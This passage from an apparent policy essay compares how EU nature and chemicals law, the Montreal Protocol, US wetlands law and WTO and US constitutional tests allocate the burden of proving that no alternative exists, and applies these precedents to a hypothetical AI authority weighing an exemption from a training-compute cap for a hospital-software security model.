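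The Court of Justice accepted that a government may, in principle, allow hunting to reduce poaching. But the authority had to show with "rigorous scientific data" that the hunt would have a net positive effect on the wolf population. The Finnish authorities' own models estimated that poachers killed about 30 wolves a year, so even if the hunt had stopped all poaching for a year, it would have killed more wolves than it saved. The hunt could have had a net benefit only by reducing poaching for longer, and the agency had not tried to estimate the hunt's effect on poaching in the areas where it issued the permits.

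The authority also had to explain, using the best relevant scientific and technical evidence, why no satisfactory alternative could achieve the same aim. The Court of Justice gave priority to measures that do not kill the protected animals, such as strict monitoring of poachers. Finland's management plan already listed more monitoring and better public information as ways to reduce poaching, but the agency never explained why these measures would not be enough.

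To judge the harm, the authority had to consider the wolves locally, nationally and across the wider natural region, and assess the permits' combined effect. The Court of Justice treated the seven wolves as part of a hunt that killed about 15% of Finland's wolves. Of the 44 wolves killed, 20 were breeding adults. The permits had only recommended that hunters spare breeding adults, but the Court required binding conditions.

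If scientific doubt remained about whether the hunt would harm the species' conservation status, the authority had to refuse the permits. This applies the precautionary principle and, in the notation used earlier, puts *s*, the standard of proof, close to 1 for this part of the test. Three Finnish courts had used the same principle in 2015 to reach the opposite result. They refused to suspend that year's permits because the hunt was meant to help the wolves, and a suspension would deprive the wolves of that help. The courts thus assumed the benefit that the authority had to prove.

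The test for alternatives is a little less absolute. An authority must reach a reasoned conclusion from the best evidence available, but it probably does not have to guarantee that nobody will ever think of another method. The judgment also did not end all hunting of strictly protected species. According to advice published by the Finnish hunters' association Metsästäjäliitto (2023), permits to combat poaching remain possible, and a government may under specific conditions grant a derogation even for a species whose status is already unfavorable.

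In March 2020 the Supreme Administrative Court ruled that the two permits were unlawful. The agency had not shown that the hunt would reduce poaching, that alternatives were inadequate or that the wolves' status would not get worse. The permits had covered about a third of the wolves in the areas concerned.

### What does not count as proof

An authority can fail to show that no alternative exists because it never looked for one. In the 1990s Portugal planned a motorway from Lisbon to the Algarve through Castro Verde, a protected area for birds. A 1999 assessment found that the road would do very significant harm to 17 species. The government went ahead without considering other routes, according to Transport & Environment's *ECJ judgement clarifies habitats protection, but is it a deterrent?*. The environmental news site edie reports that routes existed outside both the protected area and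 the nearby residential areas.

In *Commission of the European Communities v Portuguese Republic* (2006), the Court of Justice held that Portugal had broken the law by building the road without demonstrating that there was no alternative. The European Commission, which brought the case, did not have to prove that another route would have been better overall. The Court also explained that, under the ordinary test for projects near protected sites, the authority must be certain when it gives its approval that the project will be harmless, and it makes no difference if the finished project turns out to be so.

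An authority also cannot prove that no alternative exists by showing that a method is traditional. Hunters in five departments of southern France caught thrushes and blackbirds on twigs coated with glue, then used them as live decoys to attract other birds they could shoot. For the 2018–19 season, the environment minister allowed them to catch up to 42,500 birds. A 1989 decree had authorized the method "since there is no other satisfactory solution", mainly because it was traditional.

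In *Association One Voice et Ligue pour la protection des oiseaux v Ministre* (2021), the Court of Justice held that preserving a traditional hunting method is not enough to justify authorizing it. Many hunting methods are traditional, so accepting this reason would let governments authorize a large number of practices that the Birds Directive forbids. The French government had treated using glue as the purpose, which no alternative could achieve. Had it given the purpose as obtaining decoys, breeding them might have been an alternative. A developer that gives its purpose as training a particular model makes the same mistake.

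The government and the national hunters' federation replied that breeding was too expensive and that French law prohibited commercial trade in these species. Cost can count, as *WWF Österreich* later confirmed, but cannot decide the matter alone. The Court of Justice held that breeding remained relevant even though national legislation prevented it on a large scale. Otherwise a government could remove an alternative by legislating against it and then rely on its absence. An AI authority should be equally suspicious if hospitals can't use an existing tool only because of a purchasing rule that the government could change.

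An alternative that achieves very little may not count as satisfactory. Malta let hunters shoot quail and turtle doves in spring, when the birds are on their way to breed. Hunters could also legally shoot both species in autumn, but they could get so few birds then that the Court, in *Commission v Malta* (C-76/08, 2009), did not consider autumn hunting a satisfactory alternative. Malta still lost because its spring seasons killed several times as many birds as autumn hunting did, which was out of proportion to the need. By the same reasoning, a safe tool that could serve only a few hospitals would not be a satisfactory alternative, but an exemption should then cover only what the remaining hospitals need.

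### Why the authority bears the burden

In *One Voice*, the Court of Justice reasoned that courts must interpret exceptions strictly, and that the authority making the decision must prove that the conditions for each derogation are met. This fits the directives, which place the duty to protect the animals on governments rather than on the hunters who apply for permits. An authority that lifts a prohibition therefore has to justify its own conduct.

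Governments may derogate but do not have to, so an authority can still ask the applicant for evidence and refuse the application if none arrives. In effect, the applicant bears a burden of production before the authority, and the authority bears the burden of persuasion if somebody challenges the permit in court. This arrangement matters most when an authority grants an exemption on weak evidence, because opponents can then win by showing a gap in the authority's proof, even if they cannot prove that a better alternative exists.

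It also gives the authority a reason to check what it is told. Finland estimated its wolf population largely from hunters' sightings and based the hunting quota partly on those estimates, so hunters who wanted a larger quota had an incentive to report more wolves. The estimates were "potentially rather imprecise", according to a 2016 evaluation for the government's research institute. A developer that tests the tools competing with its proposed model has the same kind of incentive as those hunters.

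Who bears the burden can depend on the type of case. In 1988 the European Commission lost a case against France over rules on glue trapping much like those in *One Voice*. The Court of Justice later explained that it had ruled only that the Commission's information did not support its claims, and had not specifically examined whether the method was selective. When associations challenged the glue-trapping permits in a French court three decades later, the government had to justify them.

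*One Voice* requires detailed reasons showing that the authority compared the possible solutions and why it concluded that every condition was met. A decision that merely states that no alternative exists will not survive review. The authority must have the best relevant scientific knowledge when it grants the exemption, so it should not expect to fill gaps in its evidence after an opponent sues. Article 9 also requires it to specify the species, the permitted methods, the circumstances of time and place, who may decide on them, and what checks will follow. The checks must then take place, to confirm that the harm stays as small as the authority expected.

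### Strict on paper, weaker in practice

Hunters and some businesses consider these rules too strict. FACE, the European hunters' federation, made this argument in *Flexibility needed for large carnivore management* (2019), soon after *Tapiola*. In *Amendments to wolf protection may ease green transition permitting*, the Helsinki energy lawyers Troberg and Huttunen complain that strict conservation rules have made green energy projects harder to build.

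*Tapiola* is weak evidence that nobody could meet the test, because the Finnish agency had hardly tried. It could have studied how the 2015 hunt affected poaching before the ministry raised the national limit from 29 wolves to 46. But the critics have a point about new methods, because nobody can collect data on a method that is never allowed. For this reason, one Finnish court defended the hunt as an important experiment. A small, carefully measured trial might meet the objection, but the hunt was not small, since it killed 15% of the country's wolves.

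In June 2025 the EU moved the wolf from "strictly protected" to "protected". Maastricht University's *Who Answers the Cry of Wolf?* explains that a government can allow hunting of a species in the lower category without satisfying the conditions about reasons and alternatives, but must still maintain or restore a healthy population. The European Commission has also proposed that killing birds in the course of a project should not count as "deliberate", and so would not require a derogation, if the developer has taken proportionate precautions to avoid significant harm to the population. Parliament and the member states had not adopted the proposal when the Commission published its guidance in March 2026. Changing a prohibition openly is better than keeping it and accepting poor proof, because everyone can see which protection has been removed.

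The charge of evasion has stronger evidence. Hunters killed the 44 Finnish wolves before the courts had decided the appeals, and the final ruling came four years later. The Portuguese motorway opened in July 2001, more than five years before the Court of Justice ruled against it. EEB's *Implementation of rulings for nature conservation* (2020), a review by a federation of environmental groups, found that harmful activities sometimes continue even after a judgment. But France did eventually comply. Its highest administrative court revoked the glue permits in June 2021, according to The Local's *France bans glue trapping of birds after EU court ruling* (2021).

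Authorities can also look for a ground that is easier to prove, as Finland did when it stopped relying on the prevention of damage. Courthouse News reports that Malta authorized finch trapping as a research project, but a legal adviser to the Court of Justice concluded that it was not genuine research. Exemptions can also become routine. *Anything Goes, But…* (Darpö, 2019) describes large-scale wolf hunts in Norway, Sweden and Finland under pressure from farmers' and hunters' organizations.

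Enforcement often depends on outsiders who have time to bring challenges. Tapiola's volunteers paid €60 to register their association, filed 16 appeals in the first season and lost them all, mostly because courts held that they had no right to appeal. An AI law that copied the European test would need to let courts suspend an exemption while they consider a challenge. Otherwise, a developer could publish a model's weights under the exemption, and a ruling four years later that the authority had not examined the alternatives would not undo the release.

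### Granting the hospital-software application

Under this approach, an AI authority that wanted to grant the hospital-software application would have to name the statutory ground for the exemption and state its purpose as a specific outcome, such as repairing the flaws that could stop patient care. It would need evidence that a run of 10^26 operations is likely to find those flaws. It would also have to compare the run with existing models working alone and together, a smaller run, human specialists and isolated networks, and explain why even the best combination of these would leave critical flaws unrepaired. It could use the developer's finding that the competitor's group of models missed most of the critical flaws, but would have to check it. The authority would also have to set binding limits on the size of the run, who has access and the network they use, name who will inspect compliance,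 and consider the run's risk together with that of other exempted runs. It would then have to explain why no serious doubt remains about the run's safety. The 98% confidence in safety that was enough under the error-cost rule might not be enough here, because under *Tapiola* an authority may not weigh remaining doubt about harm against the benefits of going ahead.

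## When the applicant must show it: chemicals, ozone-depleting substances and wetlands

EU chemicals law, the treaty that protects the ozone layer and American wetlands law all require the applicant to prove that no alternative exists, whereas EU nature law requires the authority to prove it. An authority still has to check the applicant's proof, and in practice the checking has mattered about as much as who bears the burden.

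### Two routes to an authorisation

REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, dates from 2006. It lists dangerous substances, many of which cause cancer, that companies may not sell or use after a fixed date without an authorisation from the European Commission. An authorisation works much like an exemption from a ban, because REACH aims to have companies replace these substances.

Under Article 60, the Commission must normally grant an authorisation if the applicant shows that the risk from its use of the substance is adequately controlled. If the applicant cannot show this, the Commission may grant one only if the social and economic benefits outweigh the risk and there are no suitable alternatives.

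The applicant submits a report on the chemical's safety and an analysis of alternatives. The analysis must cover the alternatives' risks, whether they would work and be affordable, and any research the applicant is doing to replace the substance. The European Chemicals Agency then invites comments from anyone who knows of a substitute, including competitors. One of its expert committees gives an opinion on the risk, and another on the economics and the alternatives. The Commission then drafts a decision, and representatives of the member states vote on it.

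An AI law built this way would consider alternatives only when a developer could not show that the risk was under control, which would spare safe projects an expensive search. But the second route lets a company go ahead with a risk it has not controlled, so a legislature should not copy it for models that could cause a catastrophe. In the hospital-software example, no proof about alternatives was enough once the authority was less than about 95% confident in safety.

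### Yellow paint

Lead chromate pigments give paint a bright, durable yellow or red. They also cause cancer and harm human reproduction, and the EU's ban on using them without authorisation took effect in May 2015. In November 2013 DCC Maastricht, part of the Canadian company Dominion Colour Corporation, applied to keep selling two of them for six uses. It argued that only these pigments performed well enough for products such as warning signs, cranes, steel bridges and containers for pharmaceutical waste.

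Others disagreed. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Commission v Sweden* (2021) records that one participant in the public consultation believed that, under certain conditions, alternatives were on the EU market for every use in the application. Two member states and Norway reported that nobody used the pigments for yellow road markings on their territory, and one of those member states had banned this use 20 years earlier. *The Swedish Government sued the EU Commission* (2019), by ChemSec, a group that campaigns against hazardous chemicals, reports that paint companies also said substitutes were already in use.

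The Commission nevertheless approved all six uses in September 2016, with the support of 23 member states. Three voted against, including Sweden, and two abstained. The Commission limited sales to 2,100 tonnes a year of one pigment and 900 of the other. It also allowed customers to use the pigments only where no other substance could technically achieve the performance they needed. Customers had until June 2017 to send the agency detailed proof of that need.

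Sweden sued, and in March 2019 the EU's General Court annulled the decision. The Commission appealed to the Court of Justice, arguing that the lower court had set an impossible standard of proof, since new information can overturn any scientific assessment. The Court of Justice replied that nobody had to prove with absolute certainty that no alternatives existed. The Commission may grant an authorisation if the remaining uncertainties are "negligible", provided it has examined the matter in detail and verified enough reliable information. If the applicant's evidence falls short after that examination, the Commission must refuse.

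The condition about necessary uses did not make the decision lawful, because it only repeated what the law already required. Asking customers to prove their need by June 2017 counted against the decision, because it showed that the Commission still had doubts about alternatives when it approved the uses. REACH requires the Commission to settle those doubts before it approves a use.

An AI authority could easily make the same mistake. It might let the hospital-software developer train its model on the strict-sounding condition that engineers use it only for flaws no other tool can find. The developer's customers would then decide, after the training run, whether the run was necessary.

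The Commission also conceded that alternatives were on the market. It had counted them as unsuitable because they performed less well, and it had accepted no loss of performance. The Court of Justice held that such a threshold would be unlawful in itself, since it adds a condition that isn't in REACH and would prevent most replacement of dangerous chemicals. By the same reasoning, a developer should not be able to dismiss a smaller model for scoring two points lower on a benchmark unless it shows that those two points matter to patients.

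In the earlier worked example, the authority was 80% confident that no satisfactory alternative existed, and the error-cost calculation favored granting the exemption. Under the lead chromate test, the authority would probably have to refuse. The Court of Justice did not put a number on "negligible", but it would be hard to describe the remaining 20% chance that an alternative existed as negligible. The stricter test makes sense for a chemical known to cause cancer, though less for a run that is very probably safe but may be unnecessary.

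### What makes an alternative suitable

The General Court's judgment changed how the European Commission assesses applications. The Commission's *Assessment of Alternatives* (2020) explains that officials previously considered only whether suitable alternatives were available to the applicant, but now also consider whether they are available in general. An alternative must be safer than the listed substance and technically and economically feasible in the EU. It must also be available in practice, which depends on how much manufacturers can produce and on the legal requirements for selling it. A substitute that works only in a laboratory or in exceptional conditions doesn't count.

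If such an alternative exists but the applicant cannot use it, the applicant can still obtain an authorisation when the benefits outweigh the risk, but it must submit a substitution plan that commits it to a list of actions and a timetable for switching. This is fair to a factory owner, because rebuilding a production line takes time and the owner may have built it when the chemical was legal. A developer that has not trained its model yet has much less to rebuild. If hospitals can already buy a competitor's tool that does the job, the developer's inability to build one under the cap is not a good reason for an exemption.

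A substitution plan would be more useful where the alternative doesn't exist yet. The hospital-software developer could agree to test new models under the cap every three months and move the work to the first one that finds the critical flaws. For a late application under REACH, the alternative must already be usable on the date of the Commission's decision, and a product in an advanced stage of research doesn't qualify. That rule suits companies that want to continue something they are already doing, but a training run takes months, so tools that will be ready in time should count as alternatives.

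Competitors have an interest in how strictly the authority applies these criteria. The Swedish Chemicals Agency's *The Court of Justice of the European Union supports Sweden* (2019) welcomed the first judgment as good for companies already developing less dangerous products, because they should benefit from being ahead. A company that has invested in a safer substitute loses part of its market whenever the authority accepts that no substitute exists, so it has a strong reason to tell the authority about its product. An AI authority could use the same motive by inviting comments from the makers of smaller models.

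### One application for 1,590 factories

Chromium trioxide, which also causes cancer, gives metal parts a hard coating that resists corrosion. In 2015 a group of companies applied to keep selling it for six broad uses, on behalf of the whole supply chain. The Commission approved these uses in December 2020 with some restrictions. The European Parliament, which had objected in 2019, sued, and the Court of Justice annulled most of the contested authorisation in April 2023. The University of Copenhagen's *MRF 2023.94* (2023) reproduces the judgment in Danish with a commentary.

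The applicants estimated that 1,590 sites in the EU did functional chrome plating. Their data on workers' exposure to chromium came from 23 companies, fewer than 2% of the total. The sites differed in size, ventilation and automation, and the expert committee on risk called the lack of a link between working conditions and exposure a major uncertainty. The Commission replied that it could not expect the applicants to measure more than 1,500 sites. The judges agreed that the applicants did not need data from every site, but required the data to be representative. The burden of proof also could not shrink as the application grew, because the broadest applications would then need the least proof.

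The evidence about alternatives had a similar gap. The committee on economics concluded that there seemed to be no suitable alternative overall, but the uses were so broad that it could not rule out a few products for which companies could already switch or would soon be able to. It wanted a complete list of the products, though it acknowledged that this was hard to provide for such a broad application. The applicants had said that their request excluded products with a working substitute, but they did not specify which ones.

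The Commission tried to solve this by approving chromium trioxide only where a customer needed one of its "key functionalities", such as hardness or resistance to corrosion. As the Parliament pointed out, the list seemed to include everything the chemical does in these uses. The list also didn't specify what level of each functionality a customer had to need. Almost any metal part needs to be somewhat hard, so a customer could choose how hard its part had to be and then conclude that only chromium trioxide would work. The Court of Justice held that this left customers to decide whether alternatives existed, which is the Commission's job.

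The same could happen with the hospital-software application, which also covers power grids. If the 200 flaws in the developer's tests all came from hospital software, they would prove little about grids. Limiting the exemption to "critical flaws" would help only if the authority defined the term, for instance as flaws that let an attacker stop an infusion pump or shut down a ward's patient records.

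Before the judgment, the Commission warned that assessing every use could take thousands or even millions of evaluations and overwhelm the agency. The Court of Justice did not accept this as a reason to lower the requirements. The European Commission's *European Court of Justice Judgment in Case C-144/21* (2025), guidance for companies, allows applicants to group products that need the same functions at the same level of performance instead of assessing each one. The groups must be described precisely enough for an inspector to tell which one any product belongs to, so "various items" is too vague.

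An applicant that claims its customers would reject a substitute now needs solid evidence that it cannot accommodate any loss of performance, even after explaining to its customers why it wants to switch. AI developers will probably make this claim often, since hospitals may well prefer the most capable model on sale. A survey of hospitals' preferences would not meet the Commission's standard, but a trial might if hospital engineers used the smaller model and still missed dangerous flaws.

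### Delay that favors the applicant

A company that applies in good time may keep using a listed substance until the Commission decides. In the lead chromate case, the General Court annulled DCC Maastricht's authorisation with immediate effect to protect people's health. But as the Court of Justice of the European Union pointed out on appeal, this put the company back in the position of waiting for a decision, so it could go on selling the pigments without the limit of 3,000 tonnes in total. The annulment also removed the May 2019 end date for two of the uses. The Court of Justice therefore kept the authorisation in force until the Commission replaced it.

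In the chromium trioxide case, the Court kept the annulled authorisation in force for a year, until 20 April 2024. By May 2025, more than a year later, the European Commission still had not made a new decision on the 2015 application, so companies could continue to use the chemical and were no longer bound by the conditions of the old authorisation. The Commission attributed considerable delays to receiving far more applications than it could handle. It had also found 12 other pending applications non-compliant, mostly because the applicants had not justified the functions and performance they claimed to need, and had asked them for more information.

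An applicant that may keep using a substance while the Commission asks for more information has little reason to hurry. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, recommended that the Commission apply the burden of proof and give priority to rejecting applications without enough information. In February 2021, *Legal trouble brings chemical burns for European Commission* (Hunter, 2021), published by a federation of environmental groups, reported that the Commission had refused only a few of almost 200 applications. Some of the approved applications may have deserved approval, and companies with hopeless cases may never have applied. But in the lead chromate and chromium trioxide decisions, the Commission approved uses without the proof the law required.

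The Commission planned a revision of REACH that was supposed to simplify the authorisation system, according to the Council of the EU. ChemRadar's *EU REACH Comprehensive Revision Plan (REACH 2.0) Put on Hold*, an article from a consultancy, lists a concept of "essential use" among the planned changes. The test would probably have been whether society needs the product at all, so a company could not have justified a dangerous pigment just by showing that no other gives the same shade of yellow. An internal review board rejected a first version in September 2025. On 27 April 2026 the environment commissioner told the European Parliament that the Commission would not issue the proposal, as the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) reports. She argued that companies needed legal certainty. The Commission was instead considering changes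 that need the member states' consent but not the Parliament's, according to pinfa's *REACH revision abandoned* (2026), a notice from an industry association. Article 60 therefore still applies as the courts have interpreted it.

### Essential and critical uses of ozone-depleting substances

The idea of an essential use comes from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its members adopted criteria for essential uses in 1992, in Decision IV/25, and separate criteria for methyl bromide in 1997, in Decision IX/6. Methyl bromide is a toxic gas that farmers used to kill pests in the soil before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes.

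| | Essential use (Decision IV/25) | Critical use of methyl bromide (Decision IX/6) |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | Necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, including its cultural and intellectual life | Going without methyl bromide for this use would cause a significant market disruption |
| Alternatives | None available that are technically and economically feasible and acceptable for health and the environment | The same, but judged by what the user can obtain and what suits the crops and local circumstances |
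| Keeping use small | All economically feasible steps to minimize use and emissions | All technically and economically feasible steps |
| Existing stocks | Not enough, or not good enough, in stored or recycled supplies | The same |
| Search for substitutes | Not in the 1992 criteria | An appropriate effort to evaluate substitutes, bring them to market and get them approved, with research programs in developed countries |

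The two tests in the first row differ a great deal. An asthma inhaler that used the banned gases as a propellant could be essential because patients needed it to breathe. Growing strawberries could not meet that test, so the methyl bromide criteria refer to market disruption instead. The stricter test would be better for AI, because almost any company could claim that losing access to a more capable model would disrupt its market. Repairing hospital software would qualify under either test.

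Growers and manufacturers had to apply through their own government, which decided whether to send a nomination to an international panel of technical experts. A specialist committee on methyl bromide compared each nomination with field trials and with what growers of the same crop did elsewhere. It asked the government for missing information and could recommend the full quantity, a smaller one or nothing. It used standard assumptions, for example about how little gas a grower needs when plastic film holds it in the soil. A government that wanted more had to explain why. The treaty's members then decided at their annual meeting.

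If tomato growers in one country managed without methyl bromide, another country that claimed its growers needed it had to point to a difference in soil, pests, climate or regulation. The committee therefore did not have to find a perfect substitute itself. An AI authority could likewise ask why one hospital chain needs a restricted model when a similar chain repairs its software without one.

Applicants also had to keep looking for substitutes. Under a 1996 decision, developed countries were to ask inhaler companies to demonstrate that they were researching alternatives or working with others that were. The companies had to report confidentially to their governments on the resources they had committed and the progress they had made. Under a one-time test, a company can truthfully say that no substitute exists, even if the reason is that it has never tried to develop one. Requiring research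 makes that excuse less useful, though the authority has to judge whether the research is serious.

The quantities of methyl bromide exempted fell steeply. For 2005, the first year of the phase-out in developed countries, governments requested about 18,700 tonnes and the treaty's members authorized about 16,000. The United States received more than half of that, roughly 9,550 tonnes. Its allowance fell to about 560 tonnes for 2013 and 235 for 2016, and it requested none after that. A few other countries kept much smaller exemptions.

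This shows that most users who claimed to have no feasible alternative eventually managed without the gas. Their original claims may still have been true, because some substitutes needed years of trials and official approval. The figures also don't separate the effect of the experts' review from that of cheaper substitutes or political pressure. Many growers switched to other toxic fumigants. The treaty also leaves out methyl bromide used to keep pests from crossing borders. That use has remained at around 10,000 tonnes a year worldwide, and some nursery growers moved into that category. American users still had stocks from before 2005, so the amount authorized in a given year was not the amount they used.

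Those stocks led to a lawsuit in which an environmental group argued that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had allowed more production than the treaty's decisions permitted. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court held that these decisions were international political commitments rather than law that American courts could enforce. A nomination that international experts had reviewed carefully could therefore face almost no legal challenge in the United States. If governments set exemption criteria for AI by treaty, they would have to write them into national legislation before courts could apply them.

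A version of the rule about stocks would be useful for AI. Before allowing another run above the cap, the authority should ask whether a model that already has an exemption could do the work.

### The wetlands presumption

Applicants start from a harder position under American law. A developer that wants to fill in a protected wetland needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, which cannot issue one if a "practicable" alternative would do less damage to the aquatic environment. An alternative is practicable if it is available and feasible given cost, technology, logistics and the project's overall purpose. It can include land the developer does not own but could reasonably obtain.

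A further rule, 40 CFR 230.10(a)(3), applies when the project doesn't need to be in or near the wetland to fulfill its basic purpose. It covers a shopping center, for example, but not a marina, which has to be by the water. When the rule applies, the Corps must presume that practicable alternatives outside wetlands are available "unless clearly demonstrated otherwise", and that those alternatives would do less damage to the aquatic environment. Nobody has to name another site, so the developer loses if the evidence is too thin to tell whether one exists.

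In *Utahns for Better Transportation v. U.S. Department of Transportation* (2002), a dispute over a highway beside the Great Salt Lake, a federal appeals court said the applicant must provide detailed, clear and convincing information showing that an alternative is impracticable. The Army Corps of Engineers must then verify that information independently. The court ruled against the Corps partly because it had not properly considered a narrower road.

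The presumption has also been applied when an alternative site was no longer available. In the 1980s the Pyramid Companies wanted to build a shopping mall on Sweedens Swamp in Attleboro, Massachusetts. A dry site nearby was available when Pyramid began looking for land, but a competitor later took it. The Corps was willing to grant the permit, but the EPA, which can veto the Corps, blocked it because the dry site had been available when Pyramid entered the market. An appeals court upheld the veto in *Bersani v. Robichaud* (1988). If only current availability counted, a developer could pass over a good site, wait for somebody else to buy it and then truthfully report that it was gone. An AI developer could similarly turn down a license for an existing tool, then apply for an exemption after a rival has signed an exclusive contract for it.

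This is the easiest of the three systems to adapt to AI, because it separates purposes that need the restricted activity from those that do not. Research into how dangerous abilities emerge in models above a computing cap needs such a model. Repairing hospital software does not necessarily need one, so the authority would presume that smaller models, specialists or other tools could do it. The developer would have to overcome that presumption with test results.

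An applicant can narrow the alternatives by presenting its project as part of a larger one. In *Sylvester v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* (1989), a developer wanted to fill wetlands for a golf course in Squaw Valley, California. A golf course does not need to be built on wetlands, but an appeals court let the Corps reject distant sites because the course was to be part of a resort in the valley. An AI developer might likewise call its model part of a "unified security platform" and argue that an outside tool would not fit. The authority should accept this only if separate tools would leave hospitals less safe.

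### Who pays, who checks and who waits

Proving that there is no alternative can be slow and expensive. In *Rapanos v. United States* (2006), Justice Antonin Scalia cited research by the economists David Sunding and David Zilberman, who found that the average applicant for an individual wetlands permit spent 788 days and $271,596, not counting the cost of redesigning the project or compensating for the damage. Applicants for a general permit, which covers routine projects with small effects, averaged 313 days and $28,915. A similar short procedure might suit a university team whose run slightly exceeds a cap, if the authority has already tested the obvious alternatives for projects of that type.

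REACH lets companies share the cost by applying together, and the treaty system spread it among growers' associations and governments. Sharing went too far in the chromium trioxide case, where the 1,590 sites saved money by relying on data from 23 companies but left a gap in the proof. The European Commission still encourages joint applications, but only from companies that use the substance for the same purpose and have similar safety measures.

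The methyl bromide committee had the strongest method for checking claims, because it saw nominations from many countries year after year and could compare them. But it only advised, and the governments that made the decisions included those that wanted the exemptions. REACH's committees noticed most of the problems in the chromium trioxide application, but the Commission approved it anyway. In both systems the experts could be overruled. The EPA's power to veto wetlands permits avoids this problem, though the agency has rarely used it. An AI law could require the authority to publish its experts' doubts and to approve an application only after explaining in writing why each doubt is negligible.

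Delay helps a company that already sells a pigment, because it can keep selling while it waits, but hurts one that needs a permit before it can build a mall. A training run is like the mall, since the developer has to wait for a decision before it starts. A release may be more like the pigment. If a new restriction covers a model that customers already use, and the developer may continue while its application is pending, it is in effect exempt for as long as the authority takes to decide. An AI law should not allow this for dangerous models, and the authority should be able to impose temporary conditions that stay in force if a court later annuls its decision.

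### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Chemicals are much more standardized than AI models. A laboratory can define how hard or weather-resistant a pigment must be, test a substitute, and expect another batch with the same composition to behave in much the same way. An AI model's performance depends much more on how people run it. In the hospital-software tests, small models did far better together than alone, without anyone inventing a new model. A model that fails when queried once may also pass when queried four times, which has no equivalent in testing pigments.

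A company can also change or withdraw a model it runs on its own servers, so the tool the authority tested may not be the one hospitals can buy six months later. Substitutes appear faster than they do for chemicals, too. The Commission took more than five years to decide on chromium trioxide, and a comparison of AI models would be out of date long before that, probably within months. The authority would therefore have to record the exact version, tools and budget used for each result, and repeat the comparison shortly before it decides.

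Limiting quantities also works less well for frontier models. The treaty's members could grant a country 86% of the methyl bromide it wanted, which still left most of its growers with some, and then grant a little less each year. An authority can't ration a model's weights once they are published. It can limit the size of a training run, but nobody can be sure beforehand whether a model trained with 86% of the computing power would still find the critical flaws.

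The danger of a new frontier model is also less certain. When companies asked to keep using lead chromates and methyl bromide, regulators already knew that lead chromates cause cancer and that methyl bromide destroys ozone, so the disputes could concentrate on substitutes. With a frontier model, the authority may have to judge an unfamiliar danger and a changing set of alternatives at the same time. Tests showing that smaller models cannot find a class of flaws could even count against the developer on safety, because attackers would need its model to find those flaws.

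## When the objector must name an alternative: trade law and US constitutional scrutiny

Under the American wetlands rule, a developer can lose even if nobody has named another site. A state that breaks a trade rule must show a World Trade Organization (WTO) tribunal that its measure is necessary, but it only has to answer the alternatives that its opponent names.

### How trade tribunals test necessity

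In *US – Gambling* (2005), Antigua and Barbuda challenged three American statutes that banned remote gambling, including bets over the internet. The United States had promised to open its market to such services from abroad, but it defended the ban under an exception for measures "necessary to protect public morals or to maintain public order". The United States wanted to do something that the rules normally forbid, so its position resembled that of an AI developer applying for an exemption.

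The panel that first heard the case ruled against the United States for turning down Antigua's invitation to negotiate. It held that a state had to exhaust every reasonable alternative before it could call a ban necessary. The WTO Appellate Body reversed this, reasoning that negotiations can't be compared with a ban because their outcome is uncertain. It also held that the United States did not have to list every milder measure and show that each would fail, which would be an "impracticable and, indeed, often impossible burden".

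The defending state must first make a prima facie case that its measure is necessary. The tribunal considers how important the state's aim is, how much the measure contributes to it and how much it restricts trade. The measure need not be indispensable, but it must be much closer to indispensable than to merely helpful. If the defending state makes this case, it wins unless the complaining state names a specific alternative that trade law allows. The defending state must then show that the alternative is not "reasonably available".

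An alternative is not reasonably available if it exists only in theory, for instance because the defending state cannot adopt it, or if it would impose an undue burden, such as prohibitive costs or substantial technical difficulties. A reasonably available alternative must also let the state achieve the level of protection it wants.

The United States had evidence that remote gambling creates particular problems with money laundering, fraud, compulsive gambling and gambling by minors. (The panel rejected a similar claim about organized crime for lack of concrete evidence.) Antigua named no suitable alternative, so the United States proved its ban was necessary. Antigua objected that it had not had a proper chance to answer this defense and that the panel should have looked for alternatives itself. The Appellate Body saw no reason for the panel to pursue alternatives that Antigua had not identified.

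### Answering each alternative

The European Communities, as the EU was then known in trade disputes, came better prepared to *Brazil – Retreaded Tyres* (2007). Brazil had banned imports of retreaded tires, which are used tires with a new tread. They wear out sooner than new ones, and piles of waste tires can catch fire and spread dengue and malaria. The WTO Appellate Body approved the panel's reasons for rejecting each alternative:

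| Alternative | Why it would not do |
|---|---|
| Retreading more of Brazil's own tires, enforcing the ban on used tires better, and collecting waste tires | Brazil already had these policies, and they complemented the import ban |
| Burying tires in landfills | Toxic leaks, fires and mosquitoes |
| Stockpiling | Only temporary, and hazardous even under controlled conditions |
| Burning tires in cement kilns | Possible toxic emissions, and the best controls cost too much for some operators |
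| Recycling tires into asphalt, rubber goods and building materials | Too expensive to deal with enough tires |

The panel also concluded that the alternatives would not eliminate the risks even combined. Brazil did not have to estimate how many waste tires its ban would prevent, although the Appellate Body said such figures would have strengthened the findings.

An AI authority could copy most of this procedure, but it should not let the applicant set the level of protection. Brazil wanted to reduce the risks "to the maximum extent possible", which no method of disposing of tires could achieve. Trade tribunals accept such choices because governments are entitled to decide how much risk their people should bear, but a developer has no such right. If a developer could insist on a tool that finds every flaw in hospital software, it could reject every alternative, much as the European Commission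 did when it accepted no loss of performance in yellow paint.

The authority should also check how widely a measure is already used before counting it as an alternative. Isolating vulnerable machines from the internet can't replace the new model if every hospital already does it, but if only a third do, isolating the machines in the rest is a real alternative.

Both defending governments proved necessity but still lost part of their cases because they had made exceptions. An American statute appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races. InforMEA's *Brazil — Measures Affecting Imports of Retreaded Tyres* (2007) records that Brazil exempted some of its partners in the South American trade bloc Mercosur, and that this difference in treatment led to the European complaint. Brazilian courts had also let companies import used tires. An AI authority that exempts one developer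 can expect the next to cite that exemption in the same way, so it should record exactly what made the first case different.

### When the American government must answer

American courts follow a similar procedure when a law limits certain constitutional or statutory rights. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), civil liberties groups and others challenged a federal law against commercial websites that exposed children to sexual material. They proposed filtering software as an alternative, since parents could install it without any restriction on what adults publish. The Supreme Court held that when a law restricts speech based on its content, the government must prove that the challengers' proposed alternatives would be less effective.

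Filters block some harmless pages and miss some harmful ones, but the government had offered no specific evidence that they worked less well than the law. Filters also cover email, which the law did not, and a commission that Congress had created rated them more highly. The court left the law on hold and sent the case back for trial.

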